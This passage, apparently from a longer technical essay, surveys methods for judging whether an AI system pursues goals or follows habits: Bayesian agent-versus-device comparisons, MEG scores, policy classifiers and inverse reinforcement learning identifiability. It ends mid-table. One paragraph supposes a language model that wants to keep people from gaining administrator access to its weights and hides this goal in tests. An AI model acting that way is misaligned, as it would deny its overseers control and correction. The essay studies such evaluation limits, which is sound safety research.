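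In a sixth path, the triangle heads for one balloon but turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. The device mixture scores 64.49 and the ordinary agent mixture scores 92.14, so the odds are about a trillion to 1 in favor of a device. Wanting any single balloon doesn't explain the whole path, because an agent with that goal would have to make mistakes much of the time.

Orseau and colleagues then replace the agents with ones that can change goals. They use a *switching prior*, which covers every possible sequence of goals and assigns a probability of 1/(t+1) to a change at step t. The agent's score drops to 30.30, and the odds become about 700 trillion to 1 in favor of the triangle being an agent. The triangle's moves and the device mixture are the same in both calculations.

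The technique comes from data compression. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *Context Tree Switching*, proved that describing a sequence with $m$ changes costs at most

$$(m+1)(\log_2 N+\log_2 n)$$

bits more than using the right model at every step, where $N$ is the number of models and $n$ is the length of the sequence. One change among four goals in 64 moves therefore costs at most 16 bits. On the triangle's path, allowing changes improved the agent's score by about 89 bits. The cost also rises with each change, so a system that seemed to want something new at every step would not get a good score this way.

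Allowing for changes of goal seems right, since people change their minds and still have goals. But Orseau and colleagues allowed only agents to change in this way. They could also reasonably have included a device that replaces one table of responses with another halfway through, which might have narrowed the gap.

An evaluator who is unsure whether to allow switching can average the two models. As Veness and colleagues point out, an average with equal weights scores at most one bit worse than the better model. If she gave half the agent's weight to switching and half to fixed goals, the agent's score on this path would be at worst 31.0, and the verdict would hardly change. Leaving out the right hypothesis can worsen the score much more than adding a plausible one does.

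### How many goals are on the list

The number of candidate goals can also decide the verdict. Orseau and colleagues did not run the following case, but it follows from their formulas. Suppose the triangle takes $T$ identical steps in a single context, say moving right with an empty cell ahead. Each step is the only best move for one of $N$ equally likely goals, and is not a best move for any other. With four possible actions, the likelihoods are

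$$M_d=\frac{6}{(T+1)(T+2)(T+3)},\qquad M_g\approx\frac{1}{N(T+1)}$$

The approximation leaves out the other goals, which contribute almost nothing if each has one or two best moves of its own. Dividing the second likelihood by the first gives the odds for the agent:

$$\frac{M_g}{M_d}\approx\frac{(T+2)(T+3)}{6N}$$

For 25 steps this is 126/N. For the same movements of the triangle, four goals, as in the gridworld, give odds of about 31 to 1 for the agent. With 126 goals the odds are even, and with 1,000 they are about 8 to 1 for the device.

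The odds in favor of the agent also keep growing if the triangle keeps moving right. With four goals, they reach about 440 to 1 after 100 steps, even though nobody has moved the goal or changed anything else and both hypotheses predict another move to the right. The agent mixture gains because the probability it assigns to that move rises faster. It has one unknown error rate, while the device could have any mix of probabilities across four actions.

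That difference is a modeling choice. Orseau and colleagues describe their devices in words as giving fixed responses with occasional errors, which suggests a simpler formula with one preferred action in each context and one unknown error rate. Under that formula, the device's likelihood for the 25 steps would be about 1/104 instead of 1/3,276, and the odds for the agent would be 4/N. With four goals, the odds would be even. The 31 to 1 odds therefore come entirely from how the method describes unreliable habits, and an evaluator should not take them as evidence of a goal.

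The odds also depend on how finely the observer divides up the goals. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how anyone could distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from that of winning it by a certain margin or within a certain time. Suppose the observer in the original calculation splits the one goal that fits into ten variants that all call for the same moves. She now has 13 goals, ten of which fit, and the odds for the agent rise from about 31 to 1 to about 97 to 1. If she instead adds ten unrelated destinations, the odds fall to 9 to 1. She can prevent the rise by dividing a fixed weight among the variants, but she still has to decide which goals count as variants of one another.

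### Priors over all programs

For an observer who doesn't want to choose a small class of devices, Orseau and colleagues also consider the *Solomonoff prior*, which covers every computer program. It is meant to quantify Ockham's razor by giving a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) gives the example of a string of zeros. In an ordinary programming language, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones, so after ten zeros the prior favours another zero.

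With this prior, if some program of $\ell$ bits predicts a system's actions well, the mixture's score will never be more than $\ell$ bits worse than that program's, however long the observation lasts. Orseau and colleagues conclude that the prior's influence quickly vanishes as evidence comes in.

That is true of predictions, but not of the choice between agent and device. One of the programs is a planner, which takes the description of a goal, works out the best moves and makes them. If the planner is $c$ bits long, then adding those $c$ bits to the description of any agent's goal gives a device that behaves exactly like the agent. The odds for the agent can therefore never exceed about $2^c$ to 1, however many moves we observe. This is why Orseau and colleagues say that the prior contains an "interpreter" for all agents.

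The limit $2^c$ could be huge, but it depends on the length of a planner in some programming language, not on the system being observed. In a language with a built-in planning command, $c$ would be only a few bits, and no behaviour could be strong evidence for an agent.

The choice of language can also change what the prior predicts. Neth points out that in a suitably strange language, ten zeros followed by ones is a simpler string than all zeros, so the prior predicts a one after ten zeros. The usual reply is that such differences become negligible with enough data, but *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concedes that for a short sequence, one can always find a language that predicts any continuation one likes. The gridworld paths are short in this sense. A choice among four moves carries at most two bits, so 25 moves carry at most 50 bits, about as much as six characters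 of program text.

A universal prior over agents would probably be even more sensitive to the choice of language. Orseau and colleagues suggest basing one on AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses the Solomonoff prior to plan in any computable environment. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI misbehave drastically, and no known theorem limits the effect. An observer who used AIXI as her model of a rational agent would have the same problem, because which move counts as best would also depend on the language.

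Orseau and colleagues' suggested remedy is the *speed prior*, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002. It gives less weight to slow programs. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a variant in which a program that runs for time $t$ has the weight

$$\frac{2^{-\ell}}{t}$$

The speed prior gives less weight to a device that plans than to one that looks up responses in a table, because planning takes more computation before each move. Each doubling of the running time adds a penalty of only one bit, so a planner that takes a million times as long as a table loses about 20 bits, the equivalent of less than three characters of program text. The speed prior therefore separates the two hypotheses clearly only when planning is extremely slow or the planner's program is long.

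It also creates a bias in the other direction. The agent mixture isn't penalized for the complexity of its planning, so if every device can also be described as an agent, everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by, for example, giving a goal of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-2\ell}$. For a 20-bit goal, this lowers the prior from about one in a million to about one in a trillion. They give no argument for that exponent, but it may be reasonable, because Filan and colleagues show that a program's length also effectively counts twice in Schmidhuber's original version.

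None of these priors is practical to compute. Nobody can compute the Solomonoff prior exactly, and Filan and colleagues proved that neither speed prior is computable in polynomial time. Neth adds that computable approximations to the Solomonoff prior don't always converge with one another. An observer who uses such an approximation may therefore lose the assurance that her choice of language will eventually stop mattering.

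### When a goal-based reading is consistent

Orseau and colleagues ask which description predicts better. Other researchers ask whether a description in terms of beliefs and goals is consistent with what happens inside a system. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) start with beliefs in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*. An observer interprets each internal state of a machine as representing a belief, in the form of a probability distribution. This interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input changes the machine's state, the belief assigned to the new state is the one Bayes' rule requires.

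One example is a machine that counts two kinds of input. An observer can interpret it as estimating the bias of a coin. If a machine stores only the difference between the two counts, she can't interpret it that way, but she can still interpret it as deciding between two particular biases. If these are 2/3 and 1/3, for instance, each head doubles the odds of the first and each tail halves them.

This is a real constraint, because many machines have only a trivial reading, in which there is nothing to learn about. But a machine can also have several readings, and its internal workings don't determine which is correct. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* extends the test to goals by requiring the machine's actions to be optimal given its supposed beliefs. Those beliefs can be false, so a robot that drives to where the charger used to be can pass. The gridworld calculation treats such moves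 as errors because it assumes that the agent knows the map. However, the POMDP test requires the observer to know the machine's internal dynamics, and in its present form it excludes approximate reasoning and imperfect choices, which presumably rules out most trained networks.

Success at a task doesn't establish whether a system is pursuing a goal or following habits either. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that whenever a system can keep itself or its surroundings within some desired range, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But those beliefs may be trivial, and the observer chooses the desired range.

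McGregor and colleagues pose the most direct challenge to the agent-or-device calculation. They proved that for every deterministic behaviour, some combination of goal and beliefs makes it the only optimal behaviour. One combination that always works is for the system to believe that it must act exactly as it does, and that any deviation would permanently ruin its chances of success. They describe the result as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to detect agents by special features of their behaviour, and cite Orseau and colleagues' method as an example of such an attempt. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in this way even in principle.

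The gridworld results are consistent with the theorem. Orseau and colleagues compared devices with four named goals, and "do exactly what this table says" was not one of them. If it had been, a simplicity prior would have given it about as little weight as the table itself, since its description has to include the whole table. The theorem does rule out a verdict that holds for every possible goal. McGregor and colleagues accept that some attributions are more useful than others, but their framework can't yet rank them, and they suspect that ranking them will require accounting for limits on memory and computation.

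*Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) uses Bayes' rule without a rival habit hypothesis. Its aim is ethical: to define the preferences of any structure in a cellular automaton, a simulated world of cells that change by fixed rules. Oesterheld starts with a simplicity prior over utility functions and gives a function little credit if most other structures would satisfy it equally well. For example, increasing entropy shouldn't count as a structure's preference when entropy increases almost everywhere anyway. Structures with no real preferences are supposed to end up with a constant utility function, which makes them indifferent to everything.

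Indifference is a poor stand-in for habit, though. A wall-following robot doesn't behave as if all moves were equal, so a goal that fits its path even slightly could beat indifference. MacDermott and colleagues consider Orseau and colleagues' method the closest to their own, maximum entropy goal-directedness. They also note that Oesterheld doesn't specify a model of behaviour. Oesterheld acknowledges that the priors are "ultimately subjective". According to *Math for AI safety* (Levine, September 2026), mathematicians still need to supply precise definitions of goals and beliefs that can be used to measure those of an AI system.

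### From drawn paths to trained networks

Orseau and colleagues chose the triangle's moves themselves, designing each path to look like the work of a goal, a reflex or chance. The method's classifications match those intentions. That's a sensible first check, but the triangle had no internal mechanism against which to check the classifications. The researchers did not apply the method to any trained network, and they left a comparison with human judgements for later.

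The balloons did not move, so none of the verdicts depends on how the triangle would respond to a change. The devices could react only to the cell directly in front of them. Suppose the triangle had a habit of moving towards anything magenta that it could see from a distance. It would take much the same path to the magenta balloon as a triangle that wanted to get there, and because the list included no such habit, the method would probably classify it as an agent. The robot that turns towards a green charging light has the same kind of habit, and an evaluator would particularly want to detect it.

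Choosing contexts is even harder for larger systems. A language model almost never receives exactly the same input twice. If every input counts as a new context, the device formula gives each action a probability of 1/A regardless of what came before, which makes the habit hypothesis equivalent to random choice. For the 25 identical steps, the odds in favour of the agent with four goals are about 31 to 1 if all the steps belong to one context, but about 11 trillion to 1 if each step has its own. To get a meaningful answer about a trained model, an evaluator needs to test habits that generalise across inputs, such as the short programs that ROTE generates, and to put as much effort into finding good habits as into finding good goals.

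## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

A good list of habits for a trained network is hard to write. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem with a score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which measures how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than random choice does. An evaluator who uses MEG must specify a goal but doesn't need to list habits.

### From a goal to a score

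A goal predicts nothing until the observer adds an assumption about how competently the system pursues it. MacDermott and colleagues allow for every level of competence. For each level of success that is possible on the goal, they construct the most random policy that achieves it, so that the model assumes nothing about the agent except how well it does. (*Entropy* is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) In a *Markov decision process*, where what happens next depends only on the current situation and action, these turn out to be Boltzmann policies, with one value of β for each level of success. The observer keeps the one that best predicts the system:

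$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{A}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's own policy, $\pi_\beta$ is the Boltzmann policy for the goal $U$, and $A$ is the number of available actions. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the situations the system encounters, and logarithms are natural.

Suppose a mouse can see a piece of cheese, which is equally often on its left and its right. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, the best-fitting β is the logarithm of 2, which gives the model the same probability. The model's average log probability is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. Over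 ten runs, a score of 0.19 corresponds to odds of about 7 to 1 for the best-fitting goal model over coin-flipping, and a score of 0.69 to about 1,000 to 1.

For longer tasks, the observer starts with a guess at β. She works backwards from the last step, giving each action a value that allows for the agent's later mistakes, and turns the values into probabilities with the Boltzmann rule. Then she compares the reward this model would get with the reward the system gets. She raises β if the system gets more, lowers it if the system gets less, and repeats the calculation until the two match. This gives her the best predictor, and she can then add up its advantage over guessing.

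Because β adjusts in this way, doubling all the rewards doesn't change the score. If β were fixed at 1, a mouse that always gets the cheese would have an average log probability of −0.13 with the original rewards and −0.018 with doubled ones, although it behaves the same. A drawback is that a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69 for the cheese goal, because a negative β predicts its moves perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a minus sign could mark such cases.

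An observer may also suspect that a system has a goal without knowing which one. For example, she might think that a content recommender is trying to change its users' preferences but not know in which direction. The algorithm can then represent the goal with a neural network, adjust it along with β, and report the highest score it finds. This search can miss the goal that scores highest, so its result is only a lower bound.

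### One habit, any score

A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, can look purposeless or fully goal-directed depending on the test. If the cheese is equally often on either side, the goal of reaching it predicts the mouse's moves no better than chance, and the mouse scores 0. If the cheese is always on the left, the goal predicts every move and the mouse scores 0.69. If the cheese is on the left 80% of the time, the mouse scores 0.19, the same as the mouse that can see the cheese and usually goes for it.

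An evaluator can guard against this by scoring a habit in the same way. The last column below shows the score for the rule "go left with a fixed probability", using the best-fitting probability.

| What the mouse does | Where the cheese is | Score for the cheese goal | Score for the habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes towards the cheese 80% of the time | Either side equally | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always goes towards the cheese | Either side equally | 0.69 | 0 |
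| Always goes towards the cheese | Left 80% of the time | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Always goes left | Either side equally | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always goes left | Left 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Either of the last two | Always left | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Telling goals from habits depends on the difference between the columns. The last row shows no difference, as with the robot whose charger never moved.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG applies only to the range of situations tested. They add that two almost identical policies can get very different scores, since policies that differ only in their first action may spend the rest of the run in different places. As a remedy, they suggest calculating the score after deliberate changes to the environment, in line with Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent. For the mouse, this would mean moving the cheese. They leave this to future work.

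### Easy goals and narrow ones

A system's success at an easy goal is weak evidence that it was pursuing that goal. Suppose a mouse can move in four directions and always goes north. If there is cheese only to the north, the mouse scores 1.39 for the goal of getting cheese. Adding cheese in a second direction lowers the score to 0.69, in a third to 0.29, and in the fourth to 0, because every move would then succeed. But for the narrower goal of getting the northern cheese, the same mouse scores 1.39 in all four cases.

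The main experiments in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* show the same pattern. They use CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which an agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between them, and at each step there is a 30% chance that wind pushes the agent an extra square up. The reward per step is 10 at the goal, −10 at the cliff and −1 on every other square. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and used an optimal policy for each size. In another, they used policies that act at random between 10% and 90% of the time. For each policy, they calculated MEG for the true reward and the highest score that a neural network could find by searching for a goal.

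| Policy | Score for the true reward | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, 1 goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, 2 goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, 3 goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, 4 goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random actions | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% random actions | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% random actions | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% random actions | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% random actions | 0.008 | 0.09 |

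Adding goal squares roughly halved the score for the true reward, although the fourth square raised it slightly. The score for the best goal found stayed high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares. The search therefore selects a goal that includes only those squares, and fewer policies do well at that goal. This score is a sensible measure of evidence but a poor guide to which goal the agent has. The policy with four goal squares is optimal for reaching any of them, yet the highest-scoring goal leaves some of them out. If the nearest squares were blocked, the two goals would predict different behaviour.

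Random actions lowered the score for the true reward surprisingly far. When only 10% of actions were random, it was 2.4, compared with 37.8 for the optimal policy with one goal square, while the best goal found still scored 26.1. MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss this gap. A likely reason is that the Boltzmann model makes serious mistakes less probable than minor ones, whereas an agent that errs at random is as likely to step towards the cliff as in any other direction. Fitting those steps requires a lower β, which makes the model's predictions worse elsewhere. If so, the right goal can score low because the agent's mistakes don't fit the model.

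### What the evaluator has to supply

The score also depends on which variables the evaluator considers. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly the actions it performs, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would be pointless. MEG avoids this trivial result only if the evaluator defines goals over something other than the actions, such as the state of the environment. If she leaves out the variable that the system pursues, its score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe MEG as measuring the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides.

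One theorem in the paper makes the choice a little easier. If a system can affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate state, it scores at least as high for that state as for the outcome, provided the evaluator considers every possible goal defined over each. An agent with plans for next week must therefore also score as goal-directed about tomorrow, so the evaluator can detect this without waiting a week. For the same reason, the evaluator can't tell from the score whether a mouse that presses a lever for cheese wants the cheese or just likes pressing the lever.

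She also needs access to the environment, because the calculation involves trying out policies other than the system's own. Recordings of a deployed system aren't enough if she can't simulate the world it acted in. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop, and they warn that the method may be computationally intractable for large problems.

### Classifiers for optimised policies

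In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) look for a measure that takes less computation. They count a policy as goal-directed if it is near-optimal for many reward functions, especially *sparse* ones, which give reward in only a few situations. Sparse rewards are simpler to state and usually require planning further ahead.

In practice, they generate one set of policies by choosing random rewards and finding a near-optimal policy for each, and another set by choosing an action at random for every situation. They then train a classifier to recognise which set a policy came from. If the classifier gives a probability $p$ that somebody optimised the policy for a reward, its goal-directedness is

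$$G=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With equal numbers of each kind, this estimates the Bayes factor between the two origins, so a $p$ of 0.9 gives 9. The random policies are fixed lists of responses, so the comparison is closer to a test of goals against habits than MEG is. Xu and Rivera describe these policies as a rough stand-in for the devices in Orseau and colleagues' calculation. But the habits that training produces earn reward in familiar situations, so they look much more like the optimised policies than arbitrary lists do.

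Xu and Rivera's first test used 10,000 small random worlds with ten states each, in which the agent could always choose to stay where it was. The best clue to a policy's origin was whether it got stuck in one state. Optimised policies got stuck less often and kept more states within reach, which Xu and Rivera connect with earlier theoretical work on power-seeking. Using the same features, the classifiers could not reliably distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones.

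The second test used a simulated taxi that picks up and delivers a passenger. This time a classifier could separate policies trained on sparse and dense rewards. To check what it had learned, Xu and Rivera took policies trained on the normal taxi task and changed 70 to 80 of their 500 actions so that the taxi got trapped in loops. These broken policies should have scored lower, but the ratings stayed about the same. Swapping all the actions while keeping the taxi still wherever it had been still before also made no difference. Xu and Rivera took this as strong evidence that the classifiers were responding to something else, such as how often a policy keeps the taxi still.

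Only the third test looked inside a network. Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems. Some copies learned from every *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and others from one token chosen at random, as an analogue of sparse reward. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity then correctly ranked copies fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems by whether they had learned from one token, ten tokens or all of them. The amount of feedback therefore leaves a detectable trace in the network, but the one-token model doesn't necessarily have more of a goal, since all the copies were learning to predict text.

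Xu and Rivera acknowledge that nobody has a set of networks known to be goal-directed or not. Labelling networks by how they were trained assumes we already know whether that kind of training produces goals.

### Rajcic and Søgaard's objections

Rajcic and Søgaard deny that such scores are objective. One of their objections is the problem of granularity, that a goal can be described more or less narrowly, as in their example of the tennis match. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it still go for the cheese if it could eat it only later? An experimenter can settle some of these questions by swapping the cheese or feeding the mouse first, but finer distinctions always remain untested. The problem affects the scores too. In CliffWorld, the policy with four goal squares scores 18.9 or 35.4 depending on how narrowly the observer defines its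 goal.

A second objection concerns goals the agent cannot influence. If there is no cheese in the grid, every strategy is equally good at getting it, so a mouse wandering at random is behaving optimally. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that, under an unqualified behavioural definition, any agent is goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. They also imagine a stone that craves cheese but cannot move, and a mouse that collects black holes and will fall into one whichever way it goes.

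MEG handles all three well. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect. If every policy achieves the same result, the most random policy that achieves it is pure guessing, so it predicts behaviour no better than guessing does. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may deal with the stone but are unsure about the black hole, where the mouse's choices lead to different states. The proof's reasoning still applies, because those states are all worth the same to the mouse.

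They reply that zero is also the highest possible score in a grid without cheese, so the result doesn't establish that the mouse lacks the goal. This is correct, and it matters for safety tests. They compare the mouse to a language model that wants to stop people from getting administrator access to its weights. In a test environment where the model has no way to stop them, it will score zero for that goal regardless of what it would do elsewhere. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) similarly argues that outside obstacles can hide what a system is able to do. A zero is therefore informative only if the system had a real opportunity to pursue the goal. Researchers have addressed part of this problem for language models by developing scores that adjust for a system's capabilities.

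The objection about several agents is harder to answer. Suppose two mice compete for the same cheese, and each can respond to what the other does. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The causal models behind MEG don't allow such circular influence. Methods from game theory do, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation these methods require grows exponentially with the number of decisions. If the second mouse follows a fixed policy, the observer can treat it as part of the environment and calculate MEG as usual. This doesn't work if the second mouse adapts, because each policy the observer tries out for the first mouse changes how the second one behaves. Work on causal models of groups continues, for example in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026).

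Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations, without attributing goals. Simulations are useful, but an evaluator who has watched a simulated agent misbehave still needs to explain why it did. What the agent will do in conditions that nobody simulated depends on whether it was following a habit.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) supports the broader claim that a score depends on the observer's choices. It argues that a different choice of causal variables can turn an agent into a non-agent. MacDermott and colleagues show that this happens with Kenton and colleagues' procedure, which finds an agent in one diagram of the mouse and none in another, although the two diagrams represent essentially the same situation. MEG gives the same score for both. The best reply to the broader claim seems to be in *The Veto Variable* (2026), which argues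 that MEG makes the interpretation explicit by tying it to a stated goal. Once the evaluator has fixed the goal, the available actions and the test situations, anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same number. But that number measures how well the goal fits the behaviour, and the table of mice shows that a goal can fit a habit well.

### Measures from 2026

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approach the matter through a model's mistakes. Using at least 30 attempts at each question, they divide the model's error into *bias*, its tendency to go wrong in the same way every time, and *variance*, its tendency to give different answers on different attempts:

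$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Among attempts at the same question, longer ones were also less consistent, though about as accurate, so the difficulty of the questions does not fully explain the pattern. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest questions.

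Hägele and colleagues go further than their evidence when they infer that advanced AI systems are more likely to fail erratically than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They say the training objectives for these tasks matched what people wanted, so the tests gave little opportunity for a wrong goal to appear. Error-incoherence can also rise as a model improves. In the programming tests, they score each result as a pass or a fail. If a model passes a given check with probability $p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so the error-incoherence for that check is $p$. It therefore rises from 0 for a model that never passes to 0.9 for one that passes nine times out of ten.

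Low incoherence isn't evidence of a goal either. The blog post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as extremely coherent. So does the always-left mouse. In replies to the post, members of the research team accepted the point about the broken model, and one suggested the more precise name "cross-sample error-consistency". Understood this way, the measure is a useful first step, because an evaluator needs a consistent error before she can ask whether a goal or a habit explains it.

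Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a broader index based on American case law and philosophical accounts of intent. It combines scores for purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the purpose score depends on whether a goal remains stable when instructions are ambiguous or somebody tries to redirect the system, and purely reactive behaviour scores zero. A strong habit would also survive attempts at redirection, so stability alone can't distinguish a goal from a habit. Chiappetta and Mahari leave further validation of the index to future work.

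*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) changes a network's internal activity as well as reading it. In one set of experiments, the researchers transferred activity from one run of a language model into 250 "goal heads" in another run. They had previously linked these components to the model's choice of its next sub-goal. A second language model then judged whether the first had switched to the predicted sub-goal, and mixed results did not count as a success. This is a better test than Xu and Rivera's, because a classifier can detect information that the network never uses, while a successful transfer shows that the activity affects what the model does next. The chosen sub-goal could still be a learned response to a cue in the prompt. To find out, the experimenters would have to make that sub-goal useless for the task and see whether the model still pursued it.

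## What behaviour cannot reveal, even in principle

The measures so far all work from a limited set of observations. But even an observer who knew exactly what a system would do in every situation might still be unable to single out one explanation. Researchers who study *identifiability* try to determine when unlimited data of a given kind would be enough to do so.

### Many rewards, one policy

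Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition as

$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every action } a$$

Here $R$ lists the reward of each situation, γ is the discount factor and $I$ is the identity matrix. $P_\pi$ contains the probabilities of moving between situations under the observed policy, and $P_a$ contains those for a system that always takes action $a$. Multiplying $R$ by $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}$ gives the value of each situation, so the condition means that no other action would lead to a better situation on average.

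For the robot that turns left, this requires only that the left end be worth at least as much as the right end. Wanting the charger on the left satisfies this condition, and so does wanting to touch the left wall or avoid the right one. A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies it, because every policy is then optimal. If rewards can depend on actions, the observer can explain any fixed policy by assigning a reward of 1 to doing exactly what the policy does and 0 to anything else. The theorem of McGregor and colleagues extends this kind of trivial explanation to systems with beliefs.

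Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer rewards under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin. This excludes the constant reward, whose margin is zero, but not a reward for performing exactly the observed actions, which has a wide margin everywhere. Amin and Singh describe such rules as heuristics, because they choose among rewards that fit the behaviour equally well.

### Changes that behaviour cannot detect

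Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, set out which changes to a reward function leave behaviour the same. One of them is *potential shaping*. The observer gives each situation $s$ a number Φ(s), and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

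Suppose a robot with a discount factor of 0.9 gets a reward of 1 for reaching its charger, which ends the run. It drives from its starting point to a junction, then turns left to the charger instead of going to the empty end. Now suppose Φ is 10 at the junction and 0 everywhere else. Under the new reward function, arriving at the junction earns 9, going on to the charger earns −9, and going to the empty end earns −10. The whole trip to the charger is still worth 0.9 (9 minus 8.1), and the trip to the empty end is still worth 0. Along any route, the terms Φ adds cancel, except for one that depends only on the starting point. The two reward functions therefore call for the same moves, even though the new one rewards reaching the junction and penalises going on to the charger.

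*S′-redistribution* changes the rewards for an action's possible results while keeping their average the same. For example, the mouse on the ice slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. If it tries to go right and earns 1 for ending up on the right and 0 for slipping left, its average reward is 0.75. Rewards of −1 for ending up on the right and 6 for slipping left have the same average, so the mouse's behaviour on the ice cannot distinguish the two sets of rewards.

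| Change to the reward | Behaviour of a perfect planner | Behaviour of a Boltzmann planner with known β |
|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Same | Same |
| S′-redistribution | Same | Same |
| Doubling every reward | Same | Different |
| Any other change that keeps the best actions best | Same | Usually different |

The Boltzmann planner's behaviour reveals more because how often it makes mistakes shows how strongly it prefers one action to another. But an observer who has to estimate β, as in MEG, still can't detect doubled rewards.

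Skalse and colleagues point out that this ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits leads to the same decisions, as when the goal is to find the best policy for the same environment. It becomes serious when the environment changes. Suppose the ice melts, and going left earns nothing. The mouse goes right under the original reward, which gives it 1, but goes left under the redistributed reward, because going right now earns −1. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the effects of actions change, a reward that fitted the old behaviour perfectly might favour any action. This result requires rewards that depend on what an action leads to, and redistribution is impossible with simpler reward functions. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes a criterion for choosing a policy when the candidate rewards disagree about the new setting.

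An observer's assumption about how the system turns rewards into actions can also be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that very mild errors in this assumption can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the standard models of this process are not robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong beliefs about what actions do.

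The junction example shows how this can happen. Suppose the robot's real discount factor is 0.5 but the observer assumes it is 0.9. The rewards of 9 and −9 then fit everything she has seen. But a robot with those rewards and a discount factor of 0.5 would shuttle between the starting point and the junction for ever, because from the junction, shuttling is worth about −7.3 and charging is worth −9.

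These results concern which goal a system has. They assume that it has one and that the observer has some model of how it chooses actions. In this framework, the closest thing to having no goal is a constant reward, which no optimal behaviour can rule out.

### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the observer knows how the system chooses. They define a *planner* $p$ as anything that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so that the observed policy is

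$$\pi=p(R)$$

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" is about people, but its mathematics applies to any system. The observer already knows the system's whole policy, so she has nothing more to learn by watching. She must split that policy into a planner and a reward, which is like trying to recover two numbers from their product.

Take the robot that follows its charger wherever somebody puts it. At least four pairs give the same policy:

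| Planner | Reward | What the pair amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the best action | 1 for reaching the charger | The robot wants the charger and plans well |
| Always picks the worst action | −1 for reaching the charger | The robot wants to avoid the charger and gets every choice wrong |
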